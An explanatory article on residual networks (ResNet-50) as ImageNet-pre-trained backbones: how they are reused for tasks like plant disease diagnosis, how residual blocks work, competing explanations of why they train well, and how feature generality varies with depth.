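# Residual networks as pre-trained backbones: how general their features are and what reuse passes on

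## What a pre-trained backbone is and how ResNet became the standard one

A residual network, or ResNet, is a kind of neural network for images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), then at Microsoft Research, introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Like any neural network, it computes its answers using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a set of labelled examples are mostly right. This takes many examples, so people with a small dataset seldom train a network from scratch. Instead, they download a checkpoint, which is a set of weights saved from someone else's training run on a large source dataset, and adapt it to their own task. That first training run is called pre-training. Users keep the backbone, which turns an image into features, a list of numbers that describes it, and replace the head,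 a small final component that turns the features into the answer a particular task needs.

Most public ResNets were trained on one dataset, ImageNet-1k, which holds 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes such as tench, goldfish and great white shark. People have since used the resulting features for tasks that have nothing to do with those classes. How well the features work on such tasks, and why, matters to anyone who downloads a checkpoint.

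Suppose a plant pathologist has 2,000 photographs of leaves, each labelled as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. She wants a program to sort new photographs the same way, so she downloads ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet. The *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, gives the file size as 97.8 megabytes and the number of weights as 25,557,032. Sorting photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes is the source task, and diagnosing leaves is the target task.

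### From pixels to a diagnosis

A photograph enters ResNet-50 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a window of 7 by 7 positions with a weight for every position and colour, or 147 weights. The layer slides each filter across the photograph, and at each stop it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. This operation is called a convolution. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge between dark and light or a change from green to brown. Each filter's sums, arranged by position, form a feature map that shows roughly where the pattern occurs. Because the filters move two pixels at a time, the first layer produces 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 values. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of the layers before them, so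 they can respond to combinations of patterns.

Even the first layer can be useful on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Automatic Image-Based Plant Disease Severity Estimation Using Deep Learning*, Wang, Sun and Wang (2017) passed a photograph of a diseased apple leaf through a network trained only on ImageNet. Its first feature maps responded to the diseased spots, the leaf and the background.

At the far end of the backbone, ResNet-50 has reduced the photograph to 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features. The original head is a single linear layer. If f stands for the 2,048 features, the score for class k is

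s_k = w_k · f + b_k,

a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A thousand classes need 2,049,000 weights of this kind. None of those classes is a plant disease, so the pathologist discards the old head and attaches one with five outputs, which needs only 10,245 weights. The other 23.5 million weights, the backbone, are what she downloaded the file for.

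### What the backbone trained on

ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The full collection is organised according to WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and places them in a hierarchy. The organisers of a yearly competition fixed a list of 1,000 categories, and people often call this smaller set simply ImageNet. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and the test labels are not public (*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, 2026).

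The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, paid crowd workers checked them, and each has exactly one label. No class is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so the list cannot include both "dog" and a breed of dog. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. A year later they changed 321 of them, partly because they had added a task that required drawing a box around the object, which is hard to do for a category such as "New Zealand beach". Most ResNets were therefore trained on the quite specific source task of naming one object, usually near the middle of a web photograph, from a list that organisers drew up for a competition.

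People use ImageNet for pre-training even when they work with leaf diseases, X-rays or satellite images, which nobody had in mind when choosing its classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes pre-training on this data as common practice for people whose own labels differ from the 1,000 classes.

### Three ways to use 2,000 photographs

The pathologist could ignore the checkpoint and train ResNet-50 from scratch, starting from random weights. She would then have 2,000 examples to set 23.5 million backbone weights, while ImageNet-1k has about 640 times as many examples. The network could overfit, which means fitting its training photographs almost perfectly but doing badly on new ones. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) expected large networks to overfit "dramatically" when labelled data are scarce, and gave this as a reason to reuse pre-trained features.

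A second possibility is to use frozen features, which means the backbone's weights never change. She runs each photograph through the backbone once, stores the 2,048 numbers it produces, and trains only the new head on them. This takes little computation. Donahue and colleagues used a shallower network that processed about 40 images a second on an eight-core computer without a graphics processor. At that rate, 2,000 photographs take under a minute. Researchers also train a linear classifier on frozen features, called a linear probe, to measure how much of the information a task needs can be read out by a weighted sum of those features.

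Or she can fine-tune, which means she also updates the downloaded backbone weights by training on her own photographs. Many users fine-tune only the last part of the backbone. Wang and colleagues did so in two stages. They first froze the whole backbone and trained a new head, because a head with random weights produces large errors, and correcting them could wreck the pre-trained weights. They then unfroze the last block of the backbone and trained it together with the head, in very small steps.

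Their experiment resembles the pathologist's situation. It used 2,086 photographs of apple leaves, which botanists had sorted into four stages of the disease black rot. The best small network trained from scratch had eight convolutional layers and reached 79.3% accuracy. Adding two more layers lowered accuracy. Four networks that were pre-trained on ImageNet and partly fine-tuned reached between 80.0% and 90.4%.

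The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of architecture, because the pre-trained networks were deep and the ones trained from scratch were small. A deep network trained from scratch on the same leaves would have done so. Healthy leaves were so common that the researchers divided them into groups to balance the classes, which left 464 training photographs and 115 test photographs in each run. The gap between 79.3% and 90.4% therefore amounts to about 13 leaves. The researchers also used the test photographs to decide when to stop training, which probably made every accuracy figure too high. The best of the four pre-trained networks was VGG16, an older design than ResNet-50.

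The photographs came from PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf images. *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) reports that they were taken under controlled conditions, so they were in that respect easier than photographs taken in a field in poor light.

Other work on crops uses ResNet-50 itself in the same way. *Analysis of Few-Shot Techniques for Fungal Plant Disease Classification* starts from the ImageNet checkpoint, unfreezes the last layers, and varies the number of photographs per class from 4 to 2,000. *AI-IoT based smart agriculture pivot for plant diseases detection and treatment* describes a ResNet-50 with its top replaced by new layers, meant to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

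### Borrowed features before ResNet

Reusing pre-trained networks as backbones is older than ResNet. Until about 2012, people mostly designed the features for image recognition systems by hand. Two well-known designs, SIFT and HOG, summarise the directions of edges in small patches of an image. The best systems combined several such descriptors and fed them into elaborate classifiers.

Donahue and colleagues tested whether a network could replace this work. They trained a copy of the eight-layer network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, froze it, and fitted simple linear classifiers to features from its later layers. With 30 training images per class on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, they reached 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for a system that combined five hand-designed features. On 200 species of birds they reached 58.75%, or 64.96% with a procedure for locating the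 parts of the bird, against 56.78% for the best earlier method. The most telling test was SUN-397, because its classes are scenes such as abbeys, diners and stadiums, and the network had been trained to name objects. Its features still gave 40.94%, against 38.0% for the best earlier method.

These margins are modest, and as Donahue and colleagues point out for Caltech-101, the older systems had no access to a large outside collection like ImageNet. That doesn't matter to a practical user, since somebody else has already collected the outside data. But the results cannot separate the contribution of the network from that of the million photographs it was trained on. One control helps a little. When the researchers left the weights random, the features performed about as well as traditional hand-designed ones, so part of the result came from the architecture alone and the rest came from training.

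Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, extended the idea to tasks progressively less like the one the network was trained on. They used OverFeat, another network trained on the ImageNet competition data. For classification, they took 4,096 numbers from a late layer and trained a linear classifier on them. They repeated the test with what they called simple augmentation, adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images and applying a power transform to the features. The table gives their results in per cent, as mean average precision for PASCAL VOC and as mean accuracy for the rest.

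| Target task | Frozen features | With augmentation | Best rival without network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT-67) | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Bird species (CUB 200-2011) | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Flower species (Oxford 102) | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |

Without augmentation, the frozen features beat the best specialised system only on everyday objects, the task closest to ImageNet. With the augmentation, they also beat the best systems on scenes, birds and flowers. The leading method for indoor scenes needed weeks to select and train its detectors, and the leading methods for birds and flowers relied on marked body parts or on flowers cut out from their background, which the network features did not need. Generic features and a linear classifier came close to or beat all of these methods with far less labour.

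*A review of deep learning architectures for plant disease detection* describes a comparison of pre-trained features with SIFT on about 6,000 photographs of vines from two vineyards near Bordeaux. The features of MobileNet, a small pre-trained network, gave the best result, 91%.

### How ResNet took over

By 2014, it made sense to borrow features from an ImageNet network, and a better network could be expected to provide better ones. The competition measured progress by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is missing from a system's five best guesses. In *Deep Residual Learning*, the slides for their 2015 entry, He, Zhang and colleagues report winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when the eight-layer network won, and 6.7% in 2014, when the winner had 22 layers. Their own entry, which averaged the predictions of six ResNets, reached 3.57%. The deepest ResNet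 had 152 layers. Shortcut connections, which add a block's input to the output of its layers, made it possible to train a network that deep.

Four other first places matter more for reuse than the classification result. In the same season, the team won the ImageNet contests for object detection and localisation, and the detection and segmentation contests on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined each object. The relative margins over the runners-up ranged from 11% to 27%. These tasks require locating objects as well as identifying them. For detection, He and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of their ImageNet classifiers. When they replaced an older backbone with a ResNet in an otherwise identical detector, accuracy on COCO rose. In their slides, they concluded that their features were "well transferrable."

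ResNet also became the standard backbone because its pre-trained weights were freely available. On 4 February 2016, He (2016) announced in *Deep ResNets pre-trained models released on Caffe*, a message to users of a neural-network library, that the weights of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 were free to download. The first reply, 23 minutes later, included a request for the additional files needed for fine-tuning. By December, Simon and colleagues (2016) described networks with ImageNet pre-training as the backbone of most leading approaches in *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization*, and they released further ResNets of their own.

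Downloading the network now takes one line of code. The PyTorch function returns a network without pre-trained weights unless the user sets an argument to request them, so a pathologist who forgets it trains from scratch by accident. She also has to choose between two checkpoints, which share an architecture and a dataset but come from different training recipes. They classify 76.13% and 80.858% of the ImageNet validation images correctly on the first guess. Those percentages don't show whether the more accurate checkpoint also has better features for leaves.

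In June 2026 the ResNet paper received the Longuet-Higgins Prize at CVPR, a test-of-time award for papers published at the computer vision conference ten years earlier (IEEE Computer Society, 2026). The other winner was YOLO, a fast object detector. Past winners include the paper that introduced ImageNet, in 2019, and the R-CNN paper, in 2024 (IEEE PAMI Technical Committee, *Longuet-Higgins Prize*). R-CNN is a detector built on features from a network trained on ImageNet.

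Microsoft Research's *ResNet has received the Longuet-Higgins Prize at CVPR 2026* (2026) reports that the ResNet paper has over 320,000 citations. That figure is a poor guide to how many people reuse the weights, because presumably many of the citing papers use residual connections in networks that don't process images. The same statement says these connections are part of modern AI systems generally.

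## How ResNet-50 turns an image into features

ResNet-50 turns the pathologist's leaf photograph into 2,048 numbers by passing it through 49 convolutional layers. Before 2015, networks with more than about 20 convolutional layers were difficult to train. Shortcut connections made deeper networks easier to train, and they also affect how features build up from one layer to the next.

### The degradation problem

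Adding layers to a network should not make it fit its training data worse. Suppose someone takes a trained 18-layer network and inserts 16 extra layers that copy their input unchanged. The resulting 34-layer network gives the same answers as before, so a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist. Kaiming He and colleagues found that training did not produce one. They trained plain networks, stacks of convolutional layers without shortcuts, on ImageNet-1k. Top-1 error, the share of validation images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also had higher error on the training images throughout training, which rules out overfitting as the cause. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

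They then added a shortcut around each pair of layers and trained both networks again. The shortcuts contain no weights, so each network had the same number of weights as before. The shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error by 3.5 percentage points, to 25.03%. The 18-layer network learned faster with them, but its final error hardly changed, at 27.88%.

It was less clear why deep plain networks train badly. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the loss, a number that is high when the answers are bad. The gradient can shrink almost to nothing as it passes backwards through the layers, but He and colleagues measured gradients of healthy size in their plain networks. Training for three times as long didn't remove the problem. They guessed that such networks learn extremely slowly, but didn't explain why.

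The problem gets worse with depth. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, a plain network of 110 layers had more than 60% error, while the best ResNet of that depth had 6.43%. Shortcuts may reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 without shortcuts and by 1.51 with them. A ResNet of 1,202 layers fitted CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly but did worse on test images than the 110-layer one, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

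### The residual block

A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x,

where x is the block's input, F(x) is the output of a few convolutional layers, and the shortcut supplies the second x. With two layers, F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Here W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input alone, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. Plain layers would have to learn to copy, which is apparently hard. He and colleagues didn't expect exact copying to be ideal in practice, but they thought the ideal would often be close to it. The trained networks fit that expectation, since the layers in ResNets generally had smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and the outputs were smaller still in deeper ResNets.

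The addition works only if F(x) and x have the same shape. Where a block changes the number of channels, as people call the separate feature maps at a given depth, the shortcut needs a projection:

y = F(x) + W_s x.

W_s is a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the channels at each position separately. Kaiming He and colleagues tried three arrangements of shortcuts in the 34-layer network. Filling the missing channels with zeros gave 25.03% error, using projections only where the shape changes gave 24.52%, and using projections on every shortcut gave 24.19%. All three errors are far below the plain network's 28.54%, so fixing degradation does not require projections. ResNet-50 uses the second arrangement, with one projection in the first block of each of its four stages.

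To save computation, ResNet-50 uses blocks of three layers, called bottlenecks. The second block of the first stage, for example, receives 256 channels:

- A 1×1 convolution reduces them to 64, which takes 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights.
- A 3×3 convolution works on those 64 channels, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights.
- Another 1×1 convolution restores the 256 channels, with another 16,384 weights.

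The block has 69,632 weights in total. Two ordinary 3×3 layers on all 256 channels would need 1,179,648, about 17 times as many. A projection on this block's shortcut would add 65,536 weights and nearly double its size, so it helps that most shortcuts have no weights.

Batch normalisation follows every convolution. During training, it subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images (256 in the original recipe), divides by the channel's standard deviation, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. After training, the network uses stored averages of the means and deviations instead. These averages come with the checkpoint and were computed from ImageNet photographs, which matters when someone fine-tunes the network on other images.

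ResNet-50 seems to be trainable without batch normalisation, although people often say that batch normalisation is what makes deep networks trainable. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, trained the network with and without it. Without it, error on the training images was lower, but top-5 error on the validation images rose from 7.17% to 9.40%, so its main benefit here was better performance on new images.

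### From 224 by 224 pixels to one vector

A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window of the first layer's 64 feature maps. The window moves two positions at a time, which halves the maps' height and width to 56. The maps then pass through 16 bottleneck blocks in four stages. The shapes below follow the design of He and colleagues. The last column counts convolution weights and the learned parameters of batch normalisation.

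| Part | Blocks | Output shape | Values in output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer and pooling | – | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 9,536 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 215,808 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 1,219,584 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 7,098,368 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 14,964,736 |
| Average pooling | – | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0 |
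| ImageNet classifier | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,049,000 |

Each stage after the first halves the height and width and doubles the number of channels, so later stages keep less detail about where things are but represent more kinds of feature. Neighbouring positions in the output are 4 pixels apart in the photograph at stage 1 and 32 pixels apart at stage 4. A diseased spot 20 pixels wide therefore spans about five positions at stage 1 and less than one at stage 4. Each stage-4 value still depends on an area much wider than 32 pixels, because every 3×3 convolution combines values from neighbouring positions.

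Average pooling then takes the mean of each of the 2,048 channels over the 49 remaining positions. The resulting vector, called the penultimate features, can record that something like a brown spot is present and how strong the average response to it is, but not where on the leaf it is. By this point, the network has done about 3.8 billion multiplications and additions.

The classifier that the pathologist throws away holds 8% of the network's 25.6 million weights. Of the 23.5 million backbone weights she keeps, stage 1 has less than 1% and the three blocks of stage 4 have 64%. If she fine-tunes only the last stage, she still updates 15 million weights, which is a lot for 2,000 photographs.

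### Every block in a stage edits the same channels

In a plain network, each layer computes a new set of channels from the previous set, so channel 17 after one layer has no special relation to channel 17 after the next. In a ResNet, the addition goes channel by channel. Within a stage, channel 17 after the third block is therefore channel 17 after the first block plus what the second and third blocks added.

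He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote this as a running sum. If x_l is the input to block l, then the input to any later block L is

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1}).

The gradient has a matching form. With E for the loss,

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1})]).

The 1 comes from the shortcuts, and it lets part of the training signal at block L reach block l directly, however small the weights in between are.

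Both equations are exact only if nothing except addition happens along the shortcut path. The original design doesn't meet this condition, because a ReLU follows each addition and a projection interrupts the path at the start of each stage. He and colleagues therefore proposed a pre-activation block, which moves batch normalisation and ReLU in front of the convolutions and leaves only addition on the shortcut path within a stage. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the error of a 110-layer network from 6.61% to 6.37% and of a 164-layer network from 5.93% to 5.46%. A 1,001-layer version reached 4.62%. The standard ResNet-50 checkpoints keep the original order, so the equations hold only approximately for them and the output of each block is never negative.

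*Identity Mappings* also reports the effect of changing the shortcuts in the 110-layer network. Multiplying both the shortcut and F by 0.5 raised the error from 6.61% to 12.35%, and replacing every shortcut with a 1×1 convolution raised it to 12.22%. Learned gates, which control how much of the input to pass on and how much of F to add, gave 8.70% at best. A 1×1 convolution can copy its input exactly, so the modified network could in principle have matched the original. However, its error on the training images was higher, which suggests that it was harder to train rather than that it lacked capacity.

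In the 18-layer version, Longon (2024) found that a block's effect on individual channels ranges from leaving them nearly unchanged to overwriting them, with many ending up as a mixture of old and new (*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*). In many of the mixtures, the input responded to a pattern at a small size and the block added a response to the same pattern at a larger size, so the sum responded to both. In a follow-up test, disabling channels of this kind harmed the recognition of objects at different sizes more than disabling random channels did (*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, 2025).

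### Deleting and reordering blocks

If a block only edits its input, removing one block from a trained network should do limited damage. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, using a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted one block at a time, left its shortcut in place and measured the error without further training. For most blocks, the error didn't noticeably change. Deleting a block that reduces the resolution did modest damage. In the control, a 15-layer VGG-style network without shortcuts, removing any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved much like the 110-layer one, although the blocks that reduce resolution mattered more.

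They next deleted several blocks at once. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more, reaching about 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks missing and rising much more steeply by 20. Swapping blocks within the trained network also raised the error gradually, even though it made later blocks run before earlier ones.

Veit and colleagues explained this by expanding the sum. At each block, data can go through F or take the shortcut, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes only half of these paths, whereas deleting any layer of a plain network breaks its only path.

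Most paths are much shorter than the full network. In the 54-block ResNet, over 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks. When the researchers measured the gradient along sampled paths, it fell roughly exponentially with path length, and almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, so that it learned mainly through short paths. It had 5.96% error, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

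They concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged, but they say that ResNets are "not strict ensembles." All 2⁵⁴ paths share the same 54 blocks, whereas the members of a normal ensemble have their own weights and are trained separately.

### Refinement as a rival explanation

Greff and colleagues objected that the ensemble reading doesn't explain why a block still works when its input varies with which earlier blocks a path has skipped. They proposed instead that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later blocks improve it. Every block then receives some version of the same features and still works if that version is slightly worse. New kinds of feature appear mainly between stages, where a projection changes the channels.

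They tested the idea on ResNet-50 itself, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images. If a stage refines an estimate, a channel's value after each block should on average equal its value at the end of the stage, with errors that shrink from block to block. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank with every block.

This result supports the refinement account less strongly than it appears to. If the final value is the output of the stage's last block, which seems the natural choice, the spread would tend to shrink even if the blocks added unrelated numbers, because fewer additions remain. Greff and colleagues note that batch normalisation also encourages an average change near zero. Their test failed in stage 4, where the earlier blocks gave values that were too low on average. Stage 4 produces the penultimate features, so the refinement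 account fits least well in the stage from which most users take their features.

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues gave refinement a more precise meaning. When F is small, the final loss is approximately

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂loss/∂h_j,

where h_j is the input to block j and the sum runs over the blocks from i onwards. Training lowers the loss by making the products in the sum negative. It therefore encourages each block to move the features in a direction that reduces the loss, much as a training step moves the weights.

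One study measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient of the loss in four ResNets on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 would mean that the block moves the features exactly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and 0 would mean that the two directions are unrelated. The values were consistently negative, and more so in later blocks, but the last block of the 110-layer network reached only about −0.1, so most of what it adds is at right angles to the direction that reduces the loss. The study also applied this last block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline test images, where the network had nearly chosen a different class, rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images.

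Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that some blocks matter more than others. In their two networks without projections, the first block changed the features by up to twice their original size, and deleting it was catastrophic, while most later blocks were dispensable. In the other two networks, which had projections between stages, no single deletion did drastic damage. One of these was a wide network with 12 blocks, which is closer to ResNet-50's 16 than the 54 or 66 blocks that Veit and colleagues used.

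If later blocks repeat one operation, they should be able to share weights. Sharing them directly made the 110-layer network overfit. When each use of the shared weights had its own batch normalisation, the network had 6.62% error with about 570,000 weights. An ordinary 38-layer ResNet of the same size had 6.99% error, and the full 110-layer network, with three times as many weights, had 6.13%. The later blocks therefore perform similar but not identical operations.

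The ensemble and refinement interpretations both fit the gradual decline in performance as more blocks are deleted or reordered, so those experiments don't distinguish between them. Jastrzębski and colleagues think each may explain part of ResNet's success. The measurements consistently show that features change more gradually within a stage than between stages. Choosing intermediate features from ResNet-50 therefore mainly means choosing among its four stages, though how well each depth transfers has to be tested separately.

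### Whether shortcuts make features more general

The usual evidence that shortcuts make ResNet features transfer well is the detection result on COCO, but it doesn't separate the effect of shortcuts from that of other differences between the backbones. Replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in the same detector raised accuracy from 21.2 to 27.2, a gain that He and colleagues called "solely due to the learned representations." Using the same detector supports that wording. But the two backbones differ in depth, batch normalisation and ImageNet error (28.07% for VGG-16, 21.75% for ResNet-101) as well as in shortcuts, and any of these differences could have improved the features.

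A better test of whether shortcuts help on new tasks would compare two networks that differ only in their shortcuts and are equally accurate on the source task. The 18-layer pair comes very close, with ImageNet top-1 error rates of 27.94% without shortcuts and 27.88% with them, but Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two only on ImageNet. In the 34-layer pair, the residual network is more accurate on ImageNet, which could explain any advantage it has on a new task.

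The finished network also doesn't need shortcuts. In *Residual Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network without shortcuts alongside a ResNet, then used only the plain network. They wanted to save memory, because shortcuts account for about 40% of what ResNet-50 needs to store feature maps when it processes an image. A NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) describes the results as comparable to a ResNet's. A plain network can evidently represent a good solution if training has help finding it, which fits the copied-layers argument that introduced the degradation problem.

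Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* that shortcuts can make features worse by carrying fine detail from early layers into late ones, where more abstract features would be useful. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, to fill in hidden parts of images without labels. In their version, each shortcut multiplies its input by a factor that falls steadily with depth, from nearly 1 to 0.6. They also added connections that carry early detail directly to the part of the network that reconstructs the image. With these changes, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 67.8% to 72.7%, and the accuracy of a classifier that looks up the most similar training images rose from 27.4% to 63.9%.

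Scaling down the shortcuts ruined training in *Identity Mappings*, but the reduction there was far larger. Halving the signal at 54 successive blocks leaves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the original, while Zhang and colleagues' best settings left between a thousandth and a hundredth. Training seems to tolerate a weaker shortcut signal but not one that has practically vanished.

For someone with a ResNet checkpoint, these gains may mean little. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.9%. They say the method doesn't easily extend to contrastive learning, another way of training without labels, in which a network learns to match different views of the same image. The probes also used ImageNet, the same images as the pre-training, so they measured how easily one can read classes from the features rather than how well the features work for a very different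 task.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that weaker shortcuts help by lowering the features' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. But lower rank cannot be good in itself. In *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), the effective rank in small transformers with nine blocks and no shortcuts fell from about 39.7 after the first block to 11.3 at its lowest. Across the experiment's transformers, the two runs stuck in this low-rank state a quarter of the way through training both eventually failed, while 11 of the 15 that had recovered by then succeeded.

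Transformers may also depend on shortcuts in a way that ResNets don't. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) report in *Always Skip Attention* that the operation that mixes information between patches fails catastrophically in training without a shortcut, whereas earlier convolutional networks perform well without any. However, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Skip*, trained vision transformers without shortcuts by choosing the starting weights carefully. These models beat strong residual versions on dense prediction tasks, which need an answer for every part of an image. This result is more relevant to reuse than a probe on ImageNet, and it is evidence against the idea that features are general because of shortcuts. It is not yet known whether a convolutional network would show the same advantage.

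## How general the features are at each depth

Most people who reuse ResNet-50 take their features from the end of the fourth stage, because that is where the network ends once they remove the classifier. A common and partly justified worry is that late layers respond to whatever separates the ImageNet classes, while early layers respond to edges and colours that any vision task can use. How much using late layers reduces accuracy depends on the pre-training images and classes, and on the target task.

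### Two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured the change from general to specific features layer by layer. They trained features on one task, A, and defined their generality as how well they work for a second task, B, so a layer may be general for one pair of tasks and specific for another. Their network had eight layers and no shortcut connections, so the depths they found are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiment separated two problems that are easy to confuse.

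They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained one network on each half. They then built transfer networks, such as A3B, for which they copied the first three layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added five layers with random weights and trained those five on B. If A3B is as accurate as a network trained on B from the start, the three copied layers are general with respect to B. They repeated this with one to seven copied layers, both from A to B and from B to A. Each network took 9.5 days to train on a graphics processor, so they had few measurements at each depth.

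If A3B does worse, the copied features may be too specific to A. But cutting a network in two could also hurt performance, because neighbouring layers learn together and come to depend on each other. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added a control, B3B, whose three frozen layers came from a network trained on B. The task stays the same in B3B, so any drop in performance must come from the cut.

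The network trained on B had 62.5% accuracy on its 500 classes. With one or two copied layers, the control and the transfer network both did about as well. With three to six, the control got worse, most of all at four and five. The discarded upper layers had worked well with the same frozen features, but retraining from new random weights didn't produce equally good ones. The researchers called this fragile co-adaptation. With six or seven copied layers, the control nearly matched the original network again, since only one or two layers had to be relearned. The transfer network still fell short at that depth, so the sixth and seventh layers were specific to A. Without the control, features would have seemed to become specific from about the fourth layer.

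The two random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks. Each half gets six or seven of the 13 cat-family classes, for example. For a harder test, the researchers put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 of natural things in the other. Features transferred less well between these halves, but features from a distant task could still be better than random ones.

They also trained versions in which the copied layers could change. Fine-tuning removed the drop in accuracy caused by the cut, and the transferred networks became more accurate than networks trained only on B. The gain averaged 1.6 percentage points over all seven depths and 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Scarce data can't explain the gain, because B had 645,000 images. Longer training can't explain it either, because control networks trained on B for just as long didn't improve in the same way, and the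 transferred networks beat them by 1.4 and 1.7 points respectively. Some effect of training on A evidently remained after 450,000 further training steps on B.

Later studies mostly put a linear probe on each layer instead of building transfer networks, which takes much less compute and leaves no upper layers to retrain. The two methods can disagree about early layers. The first layer transferred almost perfectly because the seven trainable layers above it could build on its edges and colours. A linear probe on that layer would do badly at classifying objects, since no weighted sum of edges picks out a cat. Early features can therefore get low probe scores even when they are general, because the useful information in them is still hard to read out.

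### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that probe accuracy often levels off well before a network's last layer. In their account, the early layers form an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The remaining layers form a tunnel, which compresses the features while adding little accuracy.

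They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also tried 98%. For ResNet-34, the 34-layer version, they found:

| Source dataset | Classes | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29 | 30 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 17 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, the stricter threshold moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers, so this ResNet has no sharp boundary between extractor and tunnel. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network without shortcuts, the tunnel began at layer 7 or 8 on all three datasets, regardless of the threshold.

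Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's features vary noticeably. In the tunnels of plain networks, the rank fell to about the number of classes. In VGG-19, the features of each class also moved closer together while the classes moved apart. This resembles neural collapse, the tendency late in training for all examples of a class to get nearly the same features. In ResNet-34, the rank was higher and less regular, and it jumped at layer 29, where the second-to-last stage ends.

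Compression is harmless for the source task, but it can remove differences that another task needs. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes dropped inside the tunnel, and in most experiments the last layer before the tunnel worked best. Accuracy correlated closely with the numerical rank, but both could depend on something else that changes with depth.

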